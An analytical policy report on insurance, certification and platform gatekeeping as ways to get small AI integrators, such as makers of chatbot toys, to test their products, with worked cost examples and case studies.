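The ISO exclusions apply when generative AI caused the harm, whether the insured company sells AI or only uses it. Speakers at a presentation on such exclusions, reported in Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, noted that the definitions don't separate a company's internal AI tools from services it gets from others. A toymaker that sells a talking bear could lose its cover, and so could a bakery whose chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a cake contains no nuts. Form CG 35 08 is narrower because it changes only the cover for a company's products and finished work.

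Some of the new AI insurance may leave out integrators. In 2024, the insurer AXA XL added generative AI to one of its cyber policies, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models. Users of outside services such as ChatGPT don't qualify. An integrator that rents its model may therefore lose cover under an AI exclusion and not qualify for the policy meant to replace that cover. CSIS explains that an insurer can examine how a customer trained its own model, but a customer can't show the insurer how another company's model works internally.

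Other kinds of business insurance fill only part of the gap. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* finds that cyber policies, which pay for hacking and data leaks, are still the most stable source of coverage. Technology companies also buy errors and omissions insurance, which pays when their products or services fail, but some insurers now exclude AI output from these policies. If a companion app leaked a teenager's conversations and also encouraged self-harm, its maker's insurance might cover the leak but not the injury.

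### The specialist policies on offer

A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI. The table gives examples from CSIS.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model performing worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate | Insurer and customer agree on the target in advance |
| Armilla AI | Underperformance, false output and breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million per customer |
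| Testudo Global | Lawsuits over generative AI | For medium-sized and large companies |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million; the customer must meet AIUC's safety standard, with outside tests every quarter |

Better-known insurers are also entering the market. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026, and Beazley now asks customers how they manage AI before insuring them.

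CSIS treats the $50 million ceiling as a serious shortage, and for a model provider it is. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks and faces claims for billions. But $50 million is ten times what the hypothetical company would need. That company would have more trouble finding an insurer that accepts small integrators at a price it can afford.

CSIS reports no premiums for these policies, so its account doesn't show whether a company that tests gets a discount big enough to pay for the tests. It does cite a survey by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, of 600 people who buy insurance for companies. More than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% extra for explicit generative AI cover. If the invented company paid $5,000 a year for an ordinary liability policy, another 10% would be $500, but a fair premium for its AI risk would be at least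 $50,000.

### Whether insurers can tell who is careful

An insurer, like a provider under residual liability, rewards testing only if it knows which companies test. Otherwise it charges every company the same average premium, which is $150,000 if half of them test, and those that test also bear the cost of testing. If insurance is voluntary, the careful companies may drop out, leaving the insurer with riskier customers and forcing it to charge more, a problem called adverse selection. Compulsory insurance would keep the careful companies insured but would still give no company a reason to test.

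A flat premium can even make a company less careful, because a company with enough assets to make testing worthwhile would stop testing if it were fully insured. Insurers normally limit this moral hazard with a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. But the invented company can't pay more than $200,000, and even a deductible that large would make testing worth only $8,000 a year to it. The insurer could also refuse to pay if the company had lied about its tests, but then the victims might get nothing.

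For two decades, cyber insurers have had trouble telling how careful their customers are. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, argue that AI insurers will have the same trouble. According to the paper, cyber insurers mostly send customers long questionnaires instead of examining their systems. A company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly. Most insurers therefore set premiums by a customer's revenue and industry, which means that better security doesn't earn a lower price.

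Competition discourages insurers from inspecting companies more closely. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that brokers and customers press insurers to keep checks light, and that an insurer with stricter checks risks losing business to rivals. Compulsory insurance could make this worse, because companies that wanted only to satisfy the law would look for the insurer that asked the fewest questions.

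An insurer could check an app for an exposed API key with one test message, but would need much longer to find out whether a toy bear starts discussing sex after an hour of conversation. If the insurer relies on a certificate instead, its prices can be no more accurate than the certificate.

The reward for testing also depends on the victims' chances in court, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. If victims won only a quarter of the time, the gap between the two fair premiums would shrink from $200,000 to $50,000, and testing would no longer be worth its $60,000 cost. The Institute for Law & AI published, without endorsing, comments that criticise the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) for suggesting that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause. The commenters think insurance probably won't work without liability.

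### How much loss data an insurer needs

Even an insurer that knows which companies test also has to know how much testing reduces the risk of an accident. Suppose it insures 20 companies that test and 20 that don't, with the same 1% and 5% chances of an accident, respectively. In any one year, there is a 43% chance that the untested group will have no more accidents than the tested group. With 100 companies in each group, the chance falls to about 6%. But few insurers are likely to have 200 similar integrators as customers, and by the time they had collected several years of claims, the providers would have replaced the models.

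Old data can mislead insurers. Cyber insurers did not foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that cyber attackers adapt on purpose, while many AI failures are accidents. They expect insurers to do well with self-driving cars because crashes are public and happen often enough to provide useful data. A child's conversations with a toy, by contrast, are private and hard to classify.

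The size of AI losses is uncertain too. CSIS gives a range from 812 Canadian dollars, for an Air Canada chatbot's error, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. It attributes both losses to AI confidently producing false content, but that doesn't explain a copyright dispute. The range is little help in estimating how much a talking bear might cost an insurer. For that, the insurer would need records of accidents with similar products.

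Insurers might not collect records of AI incidents on their own. In cyber insurance, lawyers sometimes keep details of an incident out of the written record because victims could use those details in court. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore want governments to make companies report AI incidents. CSIS, which is much more hopeful about insurance, proposes mandatory reports for severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database for the rest.

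### Why one faulty update could cause many claims

Insurance is cheapest when accidents happen independently, because premiums from the many customers without accidents pay for the few who have one. But products built on the same AI model can fail together. For example, if a provider updates a model and the new version is more willing to tell children where to find matches, every toy that switches to it becomes more dangerous, even though the toymakers changed nothing and any tests run before the update covered only the old version.

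Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies that test, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $5 million accident. The next table compares independent accidents with accidents that all come from one faulty update.

| | Unrelated accidents | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $5 million a year | $5 million a year |
| Fair premium per company | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Large losses | More than $25 million about once in 1,900 years | $500 million once in 100 years |

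The insurer would need $500 million available to be sure of paying every claim in the second case. If investors wanted 5% a year for putting that money at risk, each company would have to pay another $250,000, five times the fair premium. The real risk is between the two columns, because integrators add their own instructions and filters, and some will catch the fault.

An insurer can spread its customers across different AI models, but this limits its risk only partly because most products run on three model families. With a third of the customers on each family, one faulty model could still cost the insurer about $167 million. The insurer would also have to know which model each product used, which nobody outside the companies involved could establish for the Kumma bear.

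Recovering the money from the provider would be difficult too. An insurer that pays a claim generally takes over its customer's right to sue whoever was at fault, but the limits in the customer's contract still apply. If each company's contract limited the provider's liability to a year of API fees ($900,000), the insurer could recover at most $90 million of the $500 million.

Insurers could ask integrators to retest before switching to a new version of the model, or to keep the old one for as long as the provider allows. For losses too large for any insurer, CSIS suggests copying the American scheme for nuclear power. Each nuclear operator buys its own insurance, the whole industry shares the next layer of losses, and the government is the backstop for losses beyond that. The order matters because a provider that expected the government to pay first would have less reason to check an update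 before releasing it.

### Whether AI insurance can do better than cyber insurance

In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the cyber insurance market grow, hoping that insurers would make their customers more secure. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to strengthen security. They describe an industry that helps customers pay for incidents and avoid liability for them. They want governments to directly require audits and tests of AI.

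Some evidence suggests that insurance can help. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, standard in the 2010s. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that some insurers require it, but say they struggle to make sure customers set it up properly. The same pattern seems likely for AI. Insurers could probably get integrators to stop exposing API keys, but would find it harder to make them test their products in long conversations.

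CSIS accepts most of this criticism of cyber insurance but argues that insurers failed because they couldn't reliably inspect customers and didn't pool their data, and that governments can supply both reliable inspections and pooled data for AI. It points out that fire insurers founded the body that still writes much of America's fire safety code, and that car insurers pay for crash tests. But a talking toy bear can change overnight, unlike an installed sprinkler or a crash-tested car model.

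AIUC already combines insurance with inspection. It could lose money if its tests miss something, so it has a better reason to test properly than a consultant who only collects a fee. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist compare this approach to the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin helped to establish in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer buildings. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC and Trout is a consultant to it, so all three have a financial interest in the argument.

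The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about whether insurers will cover AI are exaggerated. According to CSIS, they argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a separate market will develop, as it did for cyber risks. They may well be right, but that market could compensate victims without preventing any accidents. Insurers try to limit the carelessness that insurance encourages, but even if they succeed, their customers may be no more careful than they were without insurance. A judgment-proof company takes so little care that a well-informed insurer could make it more careful, but only if the law requires it to buy insurance.

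The design of such a law would affect how closely insurers examined their customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which is about the most advanced AI systems, favors a narrow mandate with high coverage limits over a broad one with low limits. For integrators, that might mean requiring several million dollars of cover for talking toys and companion apps, and none for a program that sorts email. An insurer could afford a $5,000 inspection of a toymaker that paid a $50,000 premium, but not of every company using AI if each paid $500.

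## Whether certification can tell careful companies from careless ones

A certifier can inspect a talking toy once and give its maker a certificate to show insurers, model providers and parents, so they don't each need to arrange their own inspection. But the certificate makes companies more careful only if careful ones can earn it more cheaply than careless ones, buyers notice it, and the certifier withdraws it when the product fails.

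### How accurate a certificate has to be

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives the minimum requirement from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence. Let t mean that a company is trustworthy and s that it has a certificate. The probability that a certified company is trustworthy is then:

P(t | s) = P(s | t)P(t) / [P(s | t)P(t) + P(s | not t)P(not t)]

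Seeing a certificate raises a buyer's belief that a company is trustworthy above its initial level, P(t), only if trustworthy companies are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have a certificate.

A certificate can meet this condition and still be too weak to make testing profitable. Suppose there are many companies like the invented one, half of them test, all apply for a certificate, and 90% of those that test pass. Subscribers would pay up to $40 a year more for a product if they knew the company had tested it. In the table, the reward for testing is the extra revenue a company can expect from a better chance of passing, plus the $8,000 that testing saves on its own losses.

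| Careless companies that pass | Certified companies that test | Uncertified companies that test | Extra price for a certified product | Yearly reward for testing | Worth $60,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 9% | $36 | $172,000 | Yes |
| 30% | 75% | 12.5% | $25 | $83,000 | Yes |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | $16 | $32,000 | No |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | $0 | $8,000 | No |

The certificate in the third row is informative, but a company does better by skipping the tests and hoping to get certified anyway. Testing is no longer worth its cost once a little over 40% of careless companies pass. The application fee doesn't affect this choice, because careful and careless companies both pay it.

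Letting companies choose their certifier can weaken a fairly good certificate. If 30% of careless companies pass any one inspection, and a company can try three certifiers without anyone learning of its failures, 66% of careless companies will pass at least one. The reward for testing then falls from $83,000 to about $49,000, ignoring the fees for extra attempts.

Withdrawal matters because a company loses the money its certificate brings in. In the second row, the certificate is worth $125,000 a year, or $625,000 today at the 20% discount rate used earlier. If the certifier always withdrew it after an accident, testing would save a certified company another $25,000 a year.

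### Harm that buyers do not care about

These figures assume that all the harm falls on subscribers. If it all fell on their neighbours, even a perfect certificate would add nothing to the price.

Most products probably endanger both customers and other people. With a perfect certificate that costs $10,000 a year, the invented company would test its product if subscribers suffered at least 31% of the harm. Neighbours would also benefit if the same tests covered the dangers to them. But if subscribers suffered only a fifth of the harm, they would each pay $8 a year more for the certified product, or $40,000 in total, and the company would skip the tests. Certification can therefore let customers judge quality and still leave neighbours exposed to $4 million of harm.

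Buyers' priorities also influence what certifiers check. A certifier that depends on fees from the companies it certifies will look for the faults their buyers ask about, such as leaked data.

### What the existing standards check

Companies that sell AI products to businesses often show them a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on how well a company controls its customers' data. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, sets the rules. A report can cover security, availability, the accuracy of processing, confidentiality and privacy, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. The common Type II report describes whether chosen controls worked during a past period, and Corporate Compliance Insights stresses that it is not meant to guarantee security. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements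 and what CPAs should know* notes that it is technically not a certification. Only readers who know enough about the company's systems may use the report, so it can't help consumers, such as parents choosing a toy.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. An auditor checks whether a company has suitable policies, assigns responsibility for risks and follows its own procedures. Certificates for ISO management standards normally last three years, with a smaller audit every year. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify companies under the AI standard.

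The insurance start-up AIUC requires its customers to meet a standard called AIUC-1. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm that offers AIUC-1 audits, an auditor reviews the AI agent's code, settings and logs, and the agent must also be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts, messages designed to make it misbehave. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's sales listing, the standard has 51 requirements, and the full audit takes place once a year, with further technical tests at least every quarter.

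| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main object of the check | Controls over customers' data | How the company manages AI | The company's controls and the agent's behaviour |
| Frequency | A report on a past period, usually renewed yearly | Every three years, with yearly follow-ups | Yearly audit, with tests at least quarterly |
| Could it reveal a database open to strangers? | Yes, if the database is in scope | Only indirectly | Yes, if the database is in scope |
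| Could it reveal sexual talk in a long conversation? | No | Only indirectly | Yes, if the tests include such conversations |

The toymaker behind Kumma could have had a good SOC 2 report while its bear talked about sex. It could also have met ISO/IEC 42001 with sound procedures for finding and correcting such failures, even if those procedures had missed this one. AIUC-1 comes closest to testing what a child would hear, but its main market is businesses. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from a seller of customer-service agents, presents the standard as useful to corporate buyers and their security teams.

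Under all three schemes, the company seeking approval hires its own auditor. AIUC-1 makes it harder to shop for an easy result, because AIUC runs the technical tests itself. But AIUC also accredits the auditors, and no outside body oversees AIUC. The standard also doesn't define "AI agent", so a company can decide which of its products to submit. For example, a toymaker could submit the chatbot that answers questions about deliveries but not the bear. Sensiba describes defining the product as the first step of the process.

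AIUC's investors include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. Some products that AIUC certifies may use Anthropic's models. This is another reason for an outside body to check AIUC, though it is not evidence of bias.

### What certification would cost a small company

The cheapest audits cost a small company a good part of its profit. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that the start-up Delve charged as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that included a SOC 2 Type II report and certification to another security standard. Captain Compliance, itself a compliance vendor, describes these prices as far below those of traditional auditors.

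Such a package would cost the invented company 30% to 75% of its $20,000 yearly profit and would not include testing the product's responses to users. If the company also paid for the $60,000 of safety testing, it would lose $46,000 to $55,000 a year unless it raised its price.

The audit alone would add only $1.20 to $3 a year per subscriber, which the company could recover if subscribers valued the result. For a competitor with 50,000 subscribers, the same audit would cost 12 to 30 cents per subscriber. A fixed fee therefore favours large companies, whether or not they are more careful.

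### Why a seal can attract the wrong companies

Edelman tested whether online "trust" seals went to trustworthy websites. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine sold seals that websites could display to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman compared the two membership lists with ratings from the company SiteAdvisor for about half a million of the most popular sites. SiteAdvisor's software visited sites, signed up at each one with a fresh email address to count the resulting junk mail, and installed downloads on isolated virtual computers to look for spyware.

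SiteAdvisor rated 50 of the 924 TRUSTe members in the sample (5.4%) untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman adjusted for site popularity and type, or compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

This may be because sites with something to hide had more reason to buy a seal, and it does not mean that getting one made a site worse. TRUSTe did little to stop such sites. It relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

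TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's finding, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant first had to change its website, policies or practices. Both claims could be true and Edelman could still be right if the applicants were riskier than other sites to begin with.

A better objection is that the ratings measured something TRUSTe had never promised. Its privacy rules did not restrict software downloads or the volume of email, so a site could follow them all and still flood its users with junk. (Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.) But visitors probably read the seal as a sign of general good conduct. An AI company with a SOC 2 report could benefit from the same misunderstanding if buyers took an auditor's opinion on data security to mean that its chatbot was safe for children.

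BBBOnLine charged similar fees, up to $7,000 a year against TRUSTe's $7,999, but checked applicants more closely. Only 3 of its 287 members in the sample were untrustworthy. Edelman concludes that BBBOnLine's seal had some positive value, though there are too few cases to establish this. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the estimate was in the opposite direction but not statistically significant. BBBOnLine's checks created a backlog, and it eventually closed the privacy seal to new applicants. TRUSTe had far more members.

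Edelman suggests that seals with little value survive because some buyers are naive or learn slowly. A certifier can begin with reputable members and then use the reputation they created to sell seals to worse ones. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. These figures cover all its members, not only the popular sites, and Edelman had to assume that each site had always behaved as it did at the end of the period.

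### Auditors who compete to be quick

Accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports now face similar pressure. Dozens of companies sell software that collects the evidence an auditor needs, and many promise results within weeks or even hours. Most of these companies can't sign a report, so some refer their customers to a network of accounting firms. An accounting firm that depends on these referrals has a reason not to disappoint the software company. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns accountants about software companies that set the auditor's deadline, sell the audit as part of a package or control the audit fee.

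Delve, founded in 2023 and valued at $300 million, said it used AI to speed up compliance work for more than 1,000 customers. In March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused it of producing fraudulent reports. The writer, a former client according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), alleged that Delve invented evidence of tests and board meetings and that its auditors approved reports without proper checks. Hundreds of leaked reports supposedly had identical wording.

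Delve denies this. It said shared templates were normal in the industry and only a starting point. It also said customers could choose their own auditor or one from its network of independent, accredited firms (Sherry gives both sides in *The Delve Scandal*). Its founders later called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and material taken out of context. The start-up programme Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which one founder described as parting ways.

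The most useful evidence about the reports themselves is how Delve's customers reacted, though it is inconclusive. Wispr Flow, a former client, ran an internal audit and found gaps "between policy and implementation". This suggests that the company was less careful than its paperwork indicated, but it does not show whether Delve or its auditors knew. Bland, which builds AI agents for phone calls, hired an independent auditor to recheck its controls, something that buyers who had relied on a Delve report could not easily have done.

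The AICPA has responded by changing how accountants check one another. Firms in its programme have a peer review every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). According to new guidance, a single SOC 2 file is often too little to reveal a problem. If a firm's deadlines look unreasonable, reviewers may compare about five of its SOC 2 engagements and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* says that firms whose work fails to meet professional standards may have to revise their quality controls or pay for outside reviews.

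Peer review should catch copied reports. But a peer reviewer mainly examines the auditor's files, not the client's systems, so an auditor who invents varied and plausible evidence could still pass. The client also still chooses and pays the auditor.

### What happened when someone else hired the auditors

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed those incentives. Under the existing rules, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence, and a factory could not use the same audit firm for more than three years in a row. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

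Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to randomly divide 473 factories into two groups of nearly equal size. One group kept the old system. The other had new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
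- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a factory meeting the pollution limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they presumably attracted less attention than very low ones. For particulates, Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported only 7% of factories over the limit when 59% actually were.

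The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring firms that were already more honest. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a factory could bribe a well-paid auditor whom nobody rechecks, and rechecks alone would do little if lenient auditors still got more business.

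A similar scheme for AI toys would have toymakers pay into a fund, which would assign each toymaker a certifier and buy a fifth of the certified toys from ordinary shops to test again. If a retest cost $5,000, retesting would add $1,000 to the average cost of a certificate. Buying the toys anonymously would matter, because a toymaker that knew about a test in advance could give its toy stricter instructions for that day. Gujarat's factories had a similar opportunity, since they knew when their auditor was coming.

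Gujarat's fall in pollution may be harder to copy than its honest reporting, because the regulator there could fine a factory or cut off its electricity. An accurate report that a talking bear is unsafe will change the bear only if buyers avoid it or somebody can stop its sale.

### Licensed private verifiers

Governments could license certifiers and make companies use them. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set the results they want and require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. These regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve those results, and a government could revoke the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve them.

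This would bring certificates to products whose buyers don't ask for them, which voluntary schemes can't do. But if companies choose their regulator, the regulator has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat. The scheme would then depend on whether the government can recognise a lax regulator. Accident records would be a poor guide, because a lax regulator with 20 clients like the hypothetical untested company would have a 36% chance of going a year without an accident. The government would have to retest products itself or hire someone to do it.

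Some proposals offer legal protection to companies that get a certificate. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, proposed licensing private certifiers and giving the developers they certified a defence in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Companies would then have a reason to seek certification voluntarily, and a careful company would know in advance what the law expected of it.

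A lax certificate could do harm by replacing liability that was already working. An integrator that sells the same product as the invented company but has $10 million in assets has good reason to test, because it can pay for a $5 million accident in full. The table shows this integrator's expected yearly costs, assuming that victims always win in court and that a certificate costs $15,000 and gives complete protection from liability.

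| | Company pays | Victims bear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection; company tests | $110,000 | $0 | $110,000 |
| Protection; certifier insists on testing | $75,000 | $50,000 | $125,000 |
| Protection; certifier doesn't insist | $15,000 | $250,000 | $265,000 |

If a lax certifier is available, the company will choose it and stop testing. The protection is also worth five times as much to a company that doesn't test ($250,000) as to one that does ($50,000), so it appeals most to the companies a certifier should turn away.

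However, protection from liability does little to attract the small companies that need a new reason to test. The hypothetical company stands to lose only $200,000, so escaping all liability would save it at most $10,000 a year. It would not pay $15,000 for the certificate, let alone another $60,000 for the tests.

Lawmakers could limit the damage by letting victims defeat the defence if they prove that the company or its certifier was careless. Edelman goes further and suggests making certifiers liable for negligent approvals. At the time of the study, TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certificates, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. A certifier that had to pay damages for carelessly approving an untested bear would have a reason to test properly, but only if it had enough money or insurance to cover them.

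### When the model changes

A model update can make a certificate out of date while the bear's box still carries the seal. A change made at a random time would go unchecked for about six weeks on average with quarterly tests, and about six months with yearly tests. The integrator can cause the same problem by rewriting the system prompt, switching to a cheaper model or loosening a filter.

One solution is to certify an exact combination of model version, instructions and filters, and to suspend the certificate when any part changes. That would be accurate but expensive. If the product changed four times a year and each retest cost $5,000, the invented company would spend its entire profit on retests. It might also put off useful repairs to avoid paying for another retest. Kumma's owners could choose among several models, so its maker would have had to pay to test each one or remove the choice.

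A cheaper approach is to run a short automated test after every change to a product and save long test conversations for major changes. The certifier would have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, or companies would correct only the answers they expected it to check. It would also need to hold long conversations with a random selection of products.

The certifier must also know when something changes. An integrator can report its own changes, but it may not notice when a provider updates a model under the same name. Providers could give each version a fixed name, announce changes in advance and keep the old version available until certifiers have tested the new one. An integrator that wanted to keep its certificate would have a reason to choose a provider that did this.

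## Control of access by model providers and app stores

A company that fails an inspection can keep selling its product unless somebody stops it. Model providers and app stores can stop it without a court order, because an integrator needs a model to rent and a place to sell. Companies that can refuse or withdraw either are called gatekeepers. For talking toys, online shops such as Amazon are also gatekeepers.

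A model provider or app store can intervene when an integrator opens an account, before its product goes on sale, while the product is running, or after something has gone wrong. It sees a different part of the product at each stage.

### Opening an account

In March 2026, PIRG published a test of how providers screen new customers. Its researchers applied for developer access at OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI (which makes the Grok models) and Anthropic. According to Landymore, the first four asked only for basic information, such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models or whether their product was for minors.

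The testers then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes. NBC News names the three as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so Anthropic's question did not stop the testers. NBC News also found that Anthropic requires organisations to accept extra terms about products for under-18s, but never shows those terms to applicants who register as individuals.

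The test shows that a children's product can get through sign-up, but not that it would keep its access, because PIRG's bears had no customers and the providers might have noticed a real product later from its traffic. The 15-minute figure is also less alarming than it sounds, since writing a system prompt is quick on any platform and is a small part of making a toy.

Asking applicants is useful even though they can lie. The provider can apply stricter filters to the account if the answer is truthful, and has a simple reason to close it later if the answer turns out to be false. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, told Landymore that an AI company should at least have a list of everyone who has said they want to make a product for children.

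OpenAI replied that all developers must follow its policies and that it uses classifiers (programs that automatically sort text) to help protect minors. Anthropic told NBC News that developers must use age-appropriate safeguards and tell users that the product runs on AI. Google and xAI did not respond to NBC News.

### Rules for children's products

An integrator with an account has to follow the provider's usage rules. The table shows what PIRG, Landymore and NBC News reported about four providers in March 2026.

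| Provider | Minimum age for its own chatbot | Rule for companies that build on its models | Questions PIRG met at sign-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | May make children's products, but must protect minors from content such as graphic self-harm, sex and violence | None of substance |
| Anthropic | 18 | May make products for minors, with age-appropriate safeguards | Intended use, and whether the product was for minors |
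| Google | 13 | May not make products aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them | None of substance |
| xAI | 13 | Business terms lack the age limit in the consumer terms | None of substance |

Google has the strictest rule but asked no more than OpenAI did. Toymakers that obey the rule will use another provider's model, but any that ignore it can still open an account with Google. PIRG found five toys whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini models. If those claims are true, Google is supplying the toymakers least inclined to follow its rules. A provider that forbids children's products also has little reason to publish advice on making them safe.

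### Monitoring API traffic

A provider can learn about a product and how it is used from the requests it receives. A system prompt that tells the model to play a cheerful bear for a five-year-old shows that the product is for young children, whatever the developer wrote on the sign-up form. Each request also normally includes the conversation so far, so the provider's software can detect when a long conversation becomes unsafe.

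This could catch failures that a short inspection would miss. Daily Voice reports that the safety filters of the two worst toys in PIRG's 2026 tests became less reliable as conversations continued. Brinsa's *Your Kid's AI Friend Was Delisted, Not Recalled* reports that, according to Cross, these toys seemed to forget they were talking to a child at some point in conversations of 20 to 30 minutes.

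The volume of text makes monitoring difficult. Suppose the invented company's 5,000 subscribers each receive 1,000 replies a month, and five of these 5 million replies are dangerous. A classifier that catches all five but wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag about 505 replies, of which only 1% would be dangerous. Reading them at five minutes each would take 42 hours a month for one small account. Automatically blocking all the flagged replies would take much less staff time, and users would hardly notice the loss of 500 harmless ones. Monitoring is therefore better suited to stopping individual replies than to judging whether an integrator is careful.

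Some unsafe conversations contain nothing that a classifier would normally flag. Brinsa describes a test of Grem, a plush toy from Curio, by the cybersecurity expert Ben Gillenwater. When Gillenwater raised sex and drugs or said he felt lonely, the toy advised talking to an adult. But when he said he had no adults to talk to, it offered to be his friend. Each reply is harmless by itself, but how a lonely child might interpret the last one is a problem.

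Other faults may not appear in the text. The Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, unexpectedly photographed PIRG's testers even though they had switched on a mode that should have prevented this.

A provider can also see which account sent a request, but the account may not reveal who made the product. If a toymaker buys access through a middleman, its requests may be mixed with those from many other products. If it uses a key that another developer has leaked, its requests appear to come from that developer. Gao and colleagues found readable keys in 54 iPhone apps. A suspended company could have used any of them until the key's owner noticed the charges.

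### Reviewing apps and toys before sale

Apple reviews apps and their updates before they appear in its App Store. A reviewer can try the app and compare it with its description and age rating. In November 2025, Apple added a rule that apps must disclose when they share personal data with outside AI companies and get the user's permission first. The rule covers the sharing of what a child says to an app, but not the AI model's replies.

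Much of an AI product runs outside the app that Apple reviews. In 355 of the 444 apps that Gao and colleagues tested, requests to the model went through another server, usually the developer's own. A developer can rewrite the system prompt there, or switch to a cheaper model, without submitting a new version for review. All the exploitable apps in that study had passed Apple's review, though one test message could expose the fault. Gao and colleagues want app stores to enforce secure access to models. The store reviews only the phone app that controls a talking toy, so a reviewer might never check what the toy says.

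An online shop can test the toy itself, but the large shops seem to have done little testing until late 2026. In *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, Mortimer (2026) reports that at least 28 AI chatbot toys were on sale in Britain in early November with no evidence of safety testing. Some of their makers may have tested them without publishing the results.

Later that month, NBC News found that a plush cat called AI Pixie-Paw, advertised for children as young as three, described massacres and gang rape. *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove the toy from their online stores only after NBC News contacted them. Walmart has since said that it blocks AI toys for children that don't meet its certification requirements. Either the cat met those requirements, the block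 failed to stop it, or Walmart introduced the block after the cat went on sale.

Fairplay and more than 150 other organisations and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay on 23 November. Amazon then removed toys from eight brands, and now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). On 4 December, eBay went further with a ban, everywhere it operates, on children's toys that connect to companion chatbots.

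New laws may have influenced Amazon and eBay as much as the letter did, because the shops were about to lose part of this market anyway. California will ban the sale of certain AI chatbot toys for children under 16 from 1 January 2027, for four years. New York will start a similar five-year ban on 22 February, covering toys for children aged 12 and under.

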